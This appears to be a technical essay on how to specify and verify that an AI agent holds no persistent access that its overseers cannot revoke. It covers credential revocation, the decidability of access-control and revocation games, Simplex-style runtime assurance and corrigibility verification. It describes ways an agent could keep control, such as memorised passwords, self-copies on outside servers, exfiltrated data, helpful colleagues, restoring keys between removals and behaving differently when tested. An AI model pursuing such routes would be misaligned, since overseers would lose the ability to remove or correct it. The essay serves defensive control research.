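The same reasoning applies to a memorised password. Overseers can't make the agent forget it, but they can make it useless by changing it. Microsoft likewise advises organisations, in its guidance on emergency accounts, to change the combinations of their safes when someone with access leaves. The overseers also have to end any sessions the agent opened with the old password.

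The artifact test requires deciding whether the agent's memory is part of the state. If it is, the agent violates the specification by reading a password it needs for its work. If it isn't, the agent can evade the test by memorising a key and deleting the file. The form in ChatGPT's cloud browser avoids this problem for passwords by keeping them from the model.

Knowledge of an unpatched flaw is harder to classify because there may be no credential to change. The artifact test misses it unless the test's catalogue includes software flaws. Under the survival test, the access is revocable if the overseers can end it within the window. They could fix the flaw or, if the agent reaches the machine from outside, disconnect the machine from the network without knowing what the flaw is.

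An agent might be able to discover a flaw it doesn't yet know about, and most large systems probably have undiscovered flaws. If every action the agent could in principle take counts towards control, a capable agent might control almost any connected machine before doing anything. If only known flaws count, a state could pass the test an hour before the agent finds one. Evidence about the agent's skill can improve the estimate, but someone still has to decide which of these possibilities the specification covers.

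The survival test's exemption for effects that any stranger can produce also needs a limit. If it covered running programs through a publicly known flaw, the agent's control would stop counting once the flaw became widely known.

### Copies outside the system

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revocation can't recall information that has already reached someone else. For example, an agent might copy a customer database to a computer the overseers can't reach before they end all its access to the original. The agent has then lost control if control means changing records or running programs in the company's system, but it has control that nobody can end if the list of effects includes "can read the customer records".

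Both choices are coherent, but the narrower one seems better for defining persistent access, because otherwise any agent that sent a file outside the company would have persistent access to the company's system. A separate rule should then forbid unauthorised copying. If the copied records contain working passwords, however, the agent still has a way back in, and that should count as persistent access under the survival test.

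Whether a copy of the agent's own code counts as persistent access depends on which computers the specification covers. A copy running on a rented server can't control the original machine unless it can connect back to it, but the overseers may be unable to shut the copy down. This is persistent access if the specification covers any computer on which the agent can act, but not if it covers only the company's machines. The people writing the specification have to choose between these, and should probably choose the broader definition if the agent can copy itself.

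### A person willing to restore access

Finally, suppose the overseers remove every key and session, but a colleague likes working with the agent and would give it a new account if it asked. This state passes the artifact test because a willing colleague isn't a recorded item. The result of the survival test depends on the colleague's role.

If the colleague has the authority to decide and approves the agent again through the normal procedure, the agent has received new access, and its old access did not survive. Counting this as persistence would make nearly all access persistent, since an administrator could always change their mind. But if the colleague acts against the overseers' decision, the colleague's help should count in the model as one of the agent's possible responses. The overseers can then make the access revocable by removing the colleague's power to create accounts.

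Messages and past behaviour may be evidence of whether the colleague would help, but they can't settle who has the final say when two administrators disagree about removing the agent. The specification has to name that person or group before a dispute arises, and it should require any renewed approval to come from them.

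## Can a verifier decide either test?

Even after a specification names the overseers and lists the effects that count as control, a verifier still has to compute a verdict. Checking one state for access artifacts takes little computation, because the verifier goes through the items once and looks up each type in the catalogue. Twice as many items take about twice as long.

But the specification has to hold in every state the agent's actions can reach. If the agent proposes a fixed script, the verifier can work out the states the script leads to and scan each one. It is much harder to show that the agent could never obtain a listed artifact, whatever it did.

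### Could the agent ever obtain a key?

Computer scientists call this the safety problem. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formulates it with an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that thing. A finite list of commands changes the matrix. For example, if a user's cell for a file contains "own", one command lets that user share the file by entering "read" in a friend's cell for it. Other commands delete rights, or create and destroy users, programs and files.

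The safety problem asks whether some sequence of commands could enter a given right in a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that this is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers correctly for every system. Their proof makes the matrix imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. A chain of programs represents the tape, one program per tape cell, and each program owns the next.
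2. A program's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. One extra right marks the machine's position and its current internal state.
3. Each command carries out one of the machine's moves. When the machine runs off the end of the chain, a command creates another program.

The right that stands for the machine's final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can solve the safety problem for every matrix.

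The proof relies on an unlimited supply of new programs. Without commands that create things, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Known methods for such problems can take exponential time. Real machines have finite resources, so their safety is technically decidable, but Harrison and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it easy to decide.

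In the take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder introduced in 1977, the same question takes only linear time, according to *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2005). The model is a graph whose links carry rights. A program with a "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds, and a program with a "grant" right over another can pass on its own rights. In the simplest version, where only active programs pass rights along, an agent can obtain a right if a chain of take and grant links connects it to a program that already has it. The links can point either way, as long as every program on the chain cooperates. A verifier can look for such a chain with an ordinary graph search.

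The difference arises because the take-grant rules are the same few in every system, whereas in the general model the commands are part of the problem, and someone can write them to carry out any computation. Creation alone doesn't explain it, since take-grant programs can create new programs too. The chapter *Foundational Results* in the textbook *Computer Security* describes later models that Minsky and Sandhu each used to explore the boundary between the two cases.

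Harrison and colleagues point out that the undecidability result still leaves room to decide the question for individual systems or restricted classes of systems. Overseers who design an agent's environment can choose a system with simple rules.

The wording of the safety problem also matters for revocation. Tripunitara and Li distinguish six versions of it in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. In the original version, a right that someone loses and later regains counts as a leak, because the cell lacked the right just before. In the versions they prefer, only a right that was absent at the start counts. They prove that the problem is undecidable even when limited to whether a given user can gain a given right over a given object.

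Their preferred versions suit an artifact test with a baseline, which likewise ignores whatever was there at the start. They would also miss a key that overseers delete and a scheduled job recreates. To catch returning keys, an artifact test therefore needs a new baseline after each deletion.

### Does access survive every removal?

Li and colleagues study a wider family of questions, and one of them is very close to the survival test. Their setting is trust management, in which several parties issue statements about who belongs to which group, and membership of a group can carry access. Their framework has three parts:

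- A state is the set of all statements currently in force.
- A restriction rule specifies which changes can happen. For each group, or "role", it determines whether anyone can add statements defining the role and whether anyone can remove them.
- A query is a condition on a state, such as "Alice can log in".

An existential question is whether the query is true in at least one state that the permitted changes can reach, and a universal question is whether it is true in all of them. The classical safety problem is existential because it concerns whether an untrusted person could ever get access. Li and colleagues use the term "simple availability" for the universal question of whether a person has access in every reachable state. They have in mind a trusted person, such as a manager whom nobody should be able to lock out.

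The same calculation applies when an agent takes the manager's place and the permitted changes are the removals that the overseers can make. It determines whether the agent keeps its access whatever the overseers remove. For the agent, a positive result is a warning rather than the guarantee it was for the manager.

The calculation is easy because the language is monotonic, meaning an extra statement can give someone access but can never take it away. Removing statements therefore never gives the agent access. The verifier can delete everything the overseers are able to remove and check once whether the agent still has access. If it does, no smaller set of removals would have worked either. If it doesn't, the overseers can revoke access by removing all of those statements.

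Consider a policy with five statements. Ops is the team that runs a server, and Vendor is an outside company. The arrow means "includes".

1. Ops.login ← Ops.staff
2. Ops.login ← Vendor.support
3. Ops.staff ← Agent
4. Vendor.support ← Vendor.bots
5. Vendor.bots ← Agent

The agent can log in either as a member of staff (statements 3 and 1) or as one of the vendor's bots (statements 5, 4 and 2). The table shows the result of the check for four groups of overseers. The last column shows whether the vendor could let the agent back in later by adding statements about its own roles.

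| Roles from which the overseers can remove statements | Statements left | Can the agent still log in? | Could the vendor let it back in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ops.staff | 1, 2, 4, 5 | yes, as a bot | it never left |
| Vendor.support and Vendor.bots | 1, 2, 3 | yes, as staff | it never left |
| Ops.staff and Vendor.bots | 1, 2, 4 | no | yes |
| Ops.staff and Ops.login | 4, 5 | no | no |

The third row shows that simple availability differs slightly from the survival test. The overseers can remove the agent, but the vendor can add it to Vendor.bots again, and the survival test counts control that the agent regains. A verifier can catch this by asking the classical safety question about the state that remains after the deletions. Li and colleagues show that this question can also be answered quickly in their language.

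Overseers can find out whether any plan works by considering what would happen if they deleted everything, without actually doing so. In the fourth row, deleting everything would lock out the whole staff, while deleting only statements 2 and 3 would remove the agent and leave everyone else on the staff with access.

The check takes at most cubic time, so a policy ten times as long takes up to about a thousand times as long to check. Each statement becomes a logical rule with at most two variables, and each variable can stand for any name in the policy. With about n rules and n names, there are at most about n³ cases to check.

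Standing bans and limits on the number of removals, both features of real revocation, break the shortcut. Where bans override grants, removing a statement can give someone access, and a verifier that deleted everything removable would delete the bans too. To see the effect of a limit, suppose that the agent belongs to many roles, that belonging to both roles in any of certain pairs is enough to log in, and that the overseers can cancel one membership per round. To succeed within w rounds, they must find w memberships that include at least one from every pair. This is the vertex cover problem, and every known method for it takes exponential time in the worst case. The search is still manageable when w is small, because there are only two memberships to try for any pair the agent still holds, which gives at most 2ʷ branches, or 1,024 for ten rounds.

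### Can everyone with access be suspended?

Overseers may also need a guarantee about accounts that don't exist yet, such as those of an agent's future copies. They could require that everyone who can ever log in also belongs to a group whose accounts the overseers can suspend. Li and colleagues call this kind of question containment.

Containment has no shortcut like the one for availability. Adding a login for someone outside the group makes the condition false, but so does removing someone from the group while their login remains, so checking only the smallest or largest reachable state is not enough. How hard containment is to check depends on which statements the language allows beyond simple membership and inclusion. An intersection covers anyone who belongs to two roles, such as people who are both on the staff and on call. A link covers anyone chosen by the members of a role, such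 as the helpers that staff members appoint.

| Language | Cost of availability | Cost of containment |
|---|---|---|
| Membership and inclusion only | polynomial | polynomial |
| With intersections | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| With links | polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| With both | polynomial | decidable, in coNEXP |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. In the last row, a counterexample may have to be exponentially larger than the policy. Li and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anyone will find a fast, exact method for the three harder cases. They suggest combining two approximate methods, one that is always right when it confirms containment and one that is always right when it rules containment out. A verifier could treat cases that neither method settles as failures, which would cause some false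 alarms.

### When the agent responds between removals

The deletion check misses four persistent states of the small account when the agent reacts. The overseers can remove the session, the key and the job, so deleting everything removable empties the account, and the check passes all eight states. But if the agent restores one item after each removal, the four states with two or more items are persistent.

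The problem is the restriction rules, which Li and colleagues call static because the changes they permit don't depend on the current state. An agent whose power to add statements never changed would fit this model, since the verifier could delete everything removable and then check what the agent could add back. The agent in the small account doesn't fit, because it can restore an item only while it still holds another. Li and colleagues leave state-dependent rules to future work.

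To handle such an agent, the verifier has to solve a game between the agent and the overseers. If both sides see the whole state, the verifier can do this by checking a formula in the alternating-time logic of Alur and colleagues, who showed that the check takes time proportional to the size of the game multiplied by the length of the formula. The method works backwards from the states in which the agent has lost control, as with the small account.

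However, the size of the game includes every state, and each extra item can double the number of states. An account with three items has eight states, while one with 40 has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. A method that runs in linear time in the size of the game can therefore take far longer than a linear method for take-grant systems, which scales with the number of programs and links. Alur and colleagues found that checking formulas in the more expressive logic ATL\* takes doubly exponential time, so a verifier should use the longer, plain ATL version of the revocation formula when it can.

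Hidden information adds another exponential, because the verifier has to track the set of states the account might be in, given what the overseers have seen. Suppose they see nothing and only the job reacts. At first all eight states are possible. Four remain after the overseers delete the job, two after they delete the key, and only the empty state after they end the session. This calculation is short because the plan is known. To find a plan, the verifier may have to consider every non-empty set of states, and eight states form 255 such sets.

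Chatterjee and colleagues report that games in which one side must reach a goal can be solved in polynomial time with full information. When that side sees only part of the state, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case. Their algorithm often avoids listing every set of possible states. A plan that works for one set also works for every smaller set inside it, so the algorithm stores only the largest sets for which a plan works.

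With several overseers, the problem can become undecidable. In *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, Dima and Ţiplea (2011) consider two players who cooperate against a third. The two see different parts of the state and remember everything they have seen, and each must act the same way in histories it cannot tell apart. Dima and Ţiplea use these constraints to make the pair imitate a Turing machine, so that the pair can avoid an error state forever only if the machine never halts.

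A company and its cloud provider could be in this position if each sees only its own logs. The result doesn't apply to a single overseer, or to overseers who pool everything they see. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is also decidable for some arrangements with less sharing, including hierarchical ones, where the players can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. Sharing logs in one direction may therefore help a verifier as well as the people reading the logs.

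A fixed revocation window avoids undecidability if the model has finitely many states and the overseers stop when the window closes. The overseers can receive only finitely many sequences of observations in w rounds, so a verifier could in principle try every plan. But the number of plans grows quickly with w. A single overseer with two possible observations and three removal actions per round has about 4.8 million plans for three rounds and about 4 × 10²⁹ for five.

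The artifact test and the survival test both have cheap versions and impossible ones:

| Question | Conditions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is a listed artifact present? | one known state | one pass over the items |
| Could the agent ever obtain one? | take-grant rules | linear |
| Could the agent ever obtain one? | arbitrary commands, nothing new created | PSPACE-complete |
| Could the agent ever obtain one? | arbitrary commands, unlimited creation | undecidable |
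| Does access survive every removal? | monotonic policy, no limit on removals, no reacting agent | at most cubic |
| Can the overseers force the agent out? | full information | linear in the number of states and moves |
| Can the overseers force the agent out? | one overseer with a partial view | exponential |
| Can the overseers force the agent out? | several overseers with different views, no time limit | undecidable |

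People usually argue that the artifact test is easy to compute and the survival test is hard by comparing the first row with the last three. This comparison is fair if the verifier inspects only the present state. If the specification also covers what the agent might do later, an artifact test on a system with arbitrary commands can be harder than a survival test on a system with simple commands.

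### Predicting one particular agent

A verifier could instead analyse the agent itself to predict whether it would ever resist removal. Nayebi (2025) shows in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that this is undecidable in general. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi takes an arbitrary program and builds an agent that runs it, misbehaves if the program halts and otherwise does nothing. A method that could always predict whether such an agent will misbehave could also determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

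The survival test avoids this obstacle because it covers every response available to the agent in the world model, so the verifier never has to predict what the agent will do or analyse its program. The test therefore raises false alarms about agents that could resist removal but never would.

Nayebi tries to get around the obstacle by limiting the number of steps. He claims that a verifier can decide in randomised polynomial time whether a given agent in a given environment has zero chance of violating corrigibility within a fixed horizon, but the proof supports a much weaker conclusion. The proposed test runs the agent many times, adds noise to each result to protect privacy, and labels the agent "safe" if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter. An agent that resisted shutdown in one run out of ten would normally pass.

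The gap probably can't be closed. Suppose an agent picks random values for the variables of a logical formula and misbehaves only if they make the formula true. Its chance of misbehaving is zero only if no values make the formula true. A fast and exact test for zero risk would therefore quickly solve the satisfiability problem, for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

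Sampling can still support a weaker claim, a bound on the violation rate. About 300 independent runs without a violation justify 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 do the same for 0.1%. This resembles the version of the survival test with a threshold ε, but the runs measure how one agent behaves in one environment, while the survival test covers the worst response available to any agent. Sampling is also weak evidence about an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

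Nayebi's design for a corrigible agent contains something close to a small survival test. One of the five quantities the agent maximises penalises any change in the predicted chance that its off-switch works, meaning that an "off" command from the human leads to a shut-down state. This is the fixed-plan reading with a single removal action. The test covers the agent's other routes into a system only if shutting the agent down closes them too. It would not close a route that relies on a copied key held by someone else.

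### Facts that no algorithm supplies

Every method so far takes the state and the permitted changes as given. The five-statement policy is quick to check, but the answer can be wrong if there is a sixth statement that nobody recorded, or if Ops can't remove people from Ops.staff. More computing power doesn't help with either mistake. CISA and Cisco Talos disagreed about whether an administrator could kill the firewall implant without unplugging the machine. The game was tiny, but they didn't agree on its rules.

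A verifier can allow for some kinds of ignorance. Li and colleagues point out that an unknown statement has the same effect on the analysis as one that somebody might add later. If Ops can see only statements 1 to 3, it can assume that the vendor's roles might include anyone. The check then warns that the agent may be able to log in through statement 2 until Ops deletes that statement. The warning is correct here, but it would have been a false alarm if the vendor had never admitted the agent.

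Overseers can also learn about a hidden policy by experiment. *Foundations of Logic-Based Trust Management* (Becker, Russo and Sultana, 2012) develops a logic for working out what such experiments reveal. Its central formula means "if these credentials were submitted, this would hold". Suppose a service refuses a request that comes with only proof of employment or only proof of training, but grants it with both. Then the service didn't already have the applicant recorded as an employee, because otherwise proof of training would have been enough. Becker and colleagues give axioms that prove all and only the valid statements of this kind, and a program that checks them automatically. They wrote the program partly to analyse attacks, since an agent could use the same experiments to discover which of its credentials matter.

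The logic is counterfactual because, in ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The same problem arises with revocation. As long as nobody deletes the key, "if the overseers delete the key, the agent loses access" would be true automatically, even if the agent had ten other keys. Becker and colleagues avoid this by evaluating the second part under a changed policy, which consists of the present policy plus the submitted credentials.

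To test survival of revocation, a verifier would check whether access remains under the current policy minus the deleted credentials. The deletion check does this, and it is simple when the whole policy is visible. But the logic has no operator for removal, and some of its rules rely on the fact that adding credentials never removes access. Extending the check to hidden policies would require new axioms. Without them, overseers can use the logic to find out what a provider's system would accept, but not what would happen if they revoked something.

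These methods also cannot establish what the overseers can do or how the agent might respond, because both are inputs to the calculation. Those inputs have to come from rehearsed removals and cautious assumptions about untrusted programs.

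## How far ahead must each test look?

Suppose a verifier approves an agent's work ten steps at a time, so the action horizon is 10. For the artifact test, it works out every state the agent could reach within those ten steps and scans each one for listed items, ignoring anything after step 10. For the survival test, it also has to work out what would happen if the overseers began removing the agent in any of those states. If the revocation window is 20 steps, a removal that starts at step 10 ends at step 30. In general, for an action horizon of h steps and a revocation window of w steps, the artifact test needs h steps of prediction and the survival test needs h + w.

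The survival test also takes more simulation. Even for a fixed ten-step script, the verifier has to simulate a removal from each of the ten states, which adds 200 steps. But the overseers would start the removal from only one of those states, so no real run lasts more than 30 steps. The verdict's reliability depends on the length of that run, not on the total number of simulated steps.

### What the extra steps cost

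A longer prediction gives the world model more chances to be wrong. The table uses the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)ⁿ for a proof over n steps, where the chance of error at each step is at most ε = 0.001.

| Action horizon | Revocation window | Artifact test | Survival test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.990 (10 steps) | 0.970 (30 steps) |
| 10 | 990 | 0.990 (10 steps) | 0.368 (1,000 steps) |
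| 980 | 20 | 0.375 (980 steps) | 0.368 (1,000 steps) |

When the action horizon is short, a window of 20 steps lowers confidence by two percentage points, and a window of 990 steps eliminates most of it. In the last row, the window has little effect because the long action horizon has already lowered confidence.

The bound multiplies the probabilities, which is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If errors at different steps can be related in any way, the guaranteed figure falls to 1 − nε, which is still 0.97 for 30 steps but zero for 1,000. Some relations between errors lower the risk, though. If the main doubt is whether the model omits a way into the system, the same omission affects every step, so another 20 steps add little risk.

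The bound also counts every error as a failure, which makes it pessimistic, because many errors would not change the verdict. But it is too optimistic if someone estimates ε from ordinary operation and then applies it to an agent that looks for situations the model gets wrong.

The survival test's most doubtful assumption is that ε is the same at every step. Overseers seldom remove an agent, so they know less about how the system behaves during removal than during normal operation. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey dealt with rollback, or restoring an earlier state. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeds, how much it loses or what it costs. If ε is 0.001 for the agent's ten steps but 0.01 for the 20 steps of removal, the bound in the first row drops from 0.970 to about 0.81.

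### Does this bring back long-range prediction?

Forbidding persistent access was appealing partly because the verifier didn't have to forecast far ahead. The survival test seems to lose this advantage, because to classify the current state, the verifier must predict what would happen if someone tried to remove the access, even if nobody ever does.

Strictly speaking, the prediction must extend indefinitely, because control that returns at any time after the window also counts as persistent. Predicting h + w steps is enough only if the verifier can show that an agent without control at the end of the window can never regain it.

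The best reply is that the window can be short and the verifier can do most of the predicting in advance. Let R₀ be the set of states where the agent has no control and no way to regain it. R₁ contains these states and every state from which some removal action leads into R₀ whatever the agent does. R₂ adds the states from which some removal action leads into R₁ in the same way, and so on. If the overseers can see the whole state, R_w contains exactly the states revocable within w rounds. In the small account, when only the job reacts, R₁ consists of the empty state and the three states with a single item.

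Once the verifier has stored R_w, the survival test becomes

P(s) is true if s is not in R_w.

Like the artifact test, this is a condition on the present state. While the agent works, the verifier looks only h steps ahead and checks whether each state is in the set.

Storing the set saves computation but doesn't reduce uncertainty. The verifier used the same world model to build the set, so the conclusion that the overseers could clear the account still depends on h + w steps of modelling, and the 0.970 in the first row of the table doesn't change.

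The set can also be too large to store. At one bit per state, it takes about 137 gigabytes for an account with 40 items and about 144 million gigabytes for one with 60. Sometimes a formula can replace the stored set. If the overseers can remove one item per round and nothing restores it, a state belongs to R_w whenever it has at most w items, so the verifier only has to count them.

### Recoverable states

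Control engineers have used sets like this for years to keep machines safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard design, called Simplex. Simplex pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, with a simpler baseline controller that has a safety proof. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the baseline controller before the advanced one can cause an accident.

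The module has to act before a safety violation, because by then it would be too late. A car heading for a wall at full speed from two metres away hasn't hit anything, but no brake can stop it in time. Mehmood and colleagues call a state admissible if it meets all the safety constraints, and recoverable if the baseline controller, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. The car's state is admissible but not recoverable. An agent that has done no harm but can't be removed by anyone is in a similar position.

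The decision module therefore switches to the baseline controller if the system could leave the recoverable set within one time step. It switches back only after a stricter check covering several steps, so that it doesn't keep switching between the two controllers.

Overseers need a similar margin if they inspect an account only occasionally. Suppose they can remove up to eight items within the window, and the agent can add one item per step until removal begins. If they inspect the account every five steps, they have to act as soon as they find four items, because the agent could have nine by the next inspection.

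### The black-box version

The standard design needs a baseline controller with a safety proof, which is often hard to get. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking a specific backup plan at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller builds a sequence that starts with this command and continues with backup commands meant to bring the system to safety.
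3. The decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the system. If the sequence is safe for every disturbance the model allows, it replaces the stored sequence. Otherwise the module keeps the old one.
4. The module carries out the first command of the stored sequence and keeps the rest.
5. The system moves to its next state and the cycle starts again.

If no new sequence passes the check, the module carries out the stored one and then repeats its last command indefinitely. The stored sequence must therefore be "permanently safe". A car's sequence might end with the car parked at the side of the road.

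The safety proof is a short induction. The module starts with a permanently safe sequence and replaces it only with another permanently safe one. After the module carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is still permanently safe. So the module always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty or the check runs out of time.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another. Their baseline controller came from a collision-avoidance system that had stored its decisions in a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers later compressed the table into neural networks, with some loss of accuracy. In a test with three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other when the networks alone were in control, although the standard minimum is 500 feet. Under the black-box design with a limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was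 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

The design also intervened less when there was little danger. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the black-box design let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and stay closer to their intended routes. Checking recoverability can produce fewer unnecessary interventions than a more cautious rule.

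When the design is applied to persistent access, the agent's proposed action replaces the advanced controller's command, and a revocation plan replaces the backup sequence. The verifier approves an action only if it has a plan that works from the resulting state, so it needs one working plan for that state rather than a table of all revocable states. The plan should also be able to respond to what the overseers observe, which a fixed sequence of commands can't do.

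However, Simplex assumes that the advanced controller has no other way to steer the aircraft when the decision module rejects its command. The survival test has to establish the equivalent for an AI agent, because an agent with a spare key may have another way to act. The model therefore has to include the agent's attempts to keep its access among the possible disturbances. A Simplex design that leaves them out can't be used to prove whether the overseers can remove the agent.

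### Dickson and Ammann on short guarantees

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal methods will not give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world, because the world is messy and sciences such as biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. At best, Dickson expects guarantees that cover short periods. Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, addresses the concern that these periods would be too short for the guarantees to be useful.

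Ammann concedes that nobody yet knows how far ahead a verifier can establish that a system is safe or recoverable, but she argues that a short distance may be enough. In the black-box design, for example, the verifier only has to predict about two steps of the advanced controller's behaviour, rather than prove that the controller will always be safe. If the second step would take the system out of the recoverable set, the baseline controller takes over after the first. Repeating this check can keep a system safe for much longer than two steps.

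Ammann's reply answers the claim that short guarantees are useless, but the two steps cover only the advanced controller's behaviour. Showing that a state is recoverable still requires predicting what the backup would do. In an experiment with simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues used a decision module that checked sequences of 12 commands, and then a geometric argument that the robots would never collide afterwards. In the terms used for persistent access, Ammann's reply shortens the action horizon h but leaves the window w unchanged.

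Repeated checks don't stop errors from accumulating, either. Over 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.368 whether the verifier checks them all at once or two at a time. Checking in short stretches still helps, because each check can start from the system's observed state, so earlier errors that did no lasting damage no longer matter. If only one error in 100 takes the system out of the recoverable set before anyone notices, the bound for 1,000 steps rises to about 0.99. The one-in-100 fraction is only an illustration, and it would be much higher for an agent that could hide what it had done.

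Ammann also relies on run-time monitoring, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative mode when they don't match. A commenter on her post objected that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That objection is unfair to a guarantee that depends on a model, because monitoring can reveal that the model has stopped being accurate. But monitoring can't reveal an error about removal until somebody attempts a removal, which is another reason for overseers to rehearse it.

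Ammann thinks the approach suits well-understood systems and is weaker where the outcome depends on what individual people do. By that standard, accounts and keys are good candidates, but a revocation plan that depends on one administrator answering the phone at night is a poor one. Overseers can make the outcome of such a plan easier to predict by automating the removal.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole design for a powerful AI agent. The original 2024 plan for *Safeguarded AI*, the programme that Ammann now directs, called for AI policies with safety guarantees over a finite horizon, each with a backup policy to take over when verification failed. ARIA, the British agency that funds the programme, later stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning work (ARIA, 2025). According to Ammann's 2026 plan, the agency moved the £18 million set aside for that work to general tools for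 modelling and proof. The plan still includes run-time monitoring and mathematical certificates of the kind a recoverability check needs.

### How long should the window be?

A short window makes prediction easier but misclassifies access whose removal is slow but certain. In the company email example, the session's last access token expires about an hour after the overseers sign the account out. If the agent can't use that hour to get another credential, a ten-minute window would wrongly classify its access as persistent.

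The window's length should depend on what the agent could do before its access ends. An hour may be acceptable if the agent can only read a public calendar, but not if it can make payments. If a verifier can't predict removals over that window, shortening it to suit the verifier will produce false alarms, and lengthening it to reduce them will give the agent more time to do damage.

A long window can be modelled in a few steps. If each step is one second, a two-hour window has 7,200 steps, and with ε = 0.001 the bound falls below 0.1%. If each step is instead an event, such as cancelling the refresh token, waiting for the access token to expire or confirming that it has, the whole removal might take five steps, and the bound is 99.5% with the same ε.

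This comparison overstates the benefit of merging steps, because a step that lasts an hour leaves more room for error than one that lasts a second. If the chance of an error grows in proportion to the time covered, merging steps gains nothing. Merging helps only where a dependable fact covers the whole interval, such as a service always rejecting tokens after their stated expiry time.

In Ammann's account, a sound model can include the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value, and a proof can rely on that claim as long as it is true. For revocation, it would be enough to know that every deleted key stops working within 30 minutes. Leon's ten trials with Google keys suggest such a limit but don't establish it.

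A long step must also allow for everything the agent could do during it. If the model treats the wait for a token to expire as a single event with no other actions, it will miss an agent that creates new keys while it waits.

One solution is to set two deadlines. The overseers must end the agent's ability to extend its access within a few minutes, and its remaining access must run out within a longer period. The one-hour token would pass if the agent could not renew it or use it to create anything. A key that can create more keys would fail unless the overseers could remove that power before the first deadline. This limits the most complicated part of the prediction to a few minutes, while the longer wait depends on expiry times that the overseers can look up.

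### Control that lapses and returns

A test that looks exactly w rounds ahead can also miss access that returns later. An agent might have no control when the window closes but regain it a week later because of a scheduled job, a colleague's mistake, or the overseers restoring its access themselves.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses "authority resurrection", in which a rollback restores withdrawn authority. Suppose the overseers back up a server on Monday, remove an agent's key on Tuesday and restore Monday's backup on Friday after a disk failure. The key comes back too. A simulation that stopped on Wednesday would have classified the access as revocable.

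The overseers might restore the backup at any time, so the verifier needs an argument that covers all later times at once rather than a longer simulation. Mehmood and colleagues faced the same problem and used simple geometry. Two robots moving in straight lines that never cross will not collide, however long they continue. The equivalent for an account is a set of states in which the agent has no control and which no permitted change can leave. The verifier has to examine each kind of change only once, so looking further ahead doesn't lengthen the argument.

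The argument works only if the state includes everything that could restore the access. The small account is safe once it is empty because the model contains nothing that could refill it. If a backup of the account exists, the state must include it, and the revocation plan must either delete the backup or ensure that any restoration leaves out the agent's credentials.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that checks which past authorisations a restoration must take into account, with machine-checked proofs that its method is correct. The system depends on a complete record of what happened and a complete model of the policy. The paper also warns that a compensating action, which tries to offset an earlier action instead of undoing it, can fail. A verifier that assumes these actions always succeed may therefore treat a state as revocable when it isn't.

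### When the overseers' situation changes

A stored set of revocable states reflects what the overseers could do when someone computed it. If an administrator has since left, a provider has changed how quickly it cancels keys, or a removal tool has stopped working, the set may still include states that the overseers can no longer revoke.

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an approval of saved work should not remain valid after the conditions that supported it change, so the system ties each approval to a specific version and scope. A verifier could likewise store the set with the facts it depends on, such as the administrators' permissions and the versions of the removal tools. If any of these changed, the verifier would stop using the set and compute a new one.

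Some changes come from the agent, which might delete an administrator's account. If the state includes the overseers' powers, such an action can take the system out of R_w, so the verifier can reject it beforehand. Including those powers makes the set larger but is clearly better than treating them as fixed.

Checking a plan at every step, as the black-box design does, reduces the danger of relying on an old table. But both methods depend on the model's description of the overseers. If that description includes a power they have lost, a fresh check will be wrong too.

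### What the artifact test assumes about the future

The artifact test also depends on predictions, even though the verifier checks only present states. Someone who adds "key" to the catalogue is predicting that keys tend to give lasting control. Passing a state with no listed items relies on the prediction that an agent without them has no lasting control.

These predictions don't account for the particular system. A catalogue with a single entry for credentials treats Google's API keys, which keep working for many minutes after deletion, the same as Google's service account keys, which stop working within seconds. The survival test requires a separate prediction for each type of key. This takes more work, but it makes the assumption visible and lets the overseers test it.

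The hidden prediction also changes how to read the error bounds. With an action horizon of 10 and a window of 20, the artifact test's 0.990 is a bound on the probability that the agent really has no listed item, while the survival test's 0.970 is a bound on the probability that the overseers could really end its control. Comparing the two requires multiplying 0.990 by q, the probability that a state without listed items is revocable.

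The artifact test then gives the higher figure only if q is above 0.970/0.990, or about 0.98. In general the threshold is (1 − ε)ʷ, so it depends only on the window and the error rate during removal.

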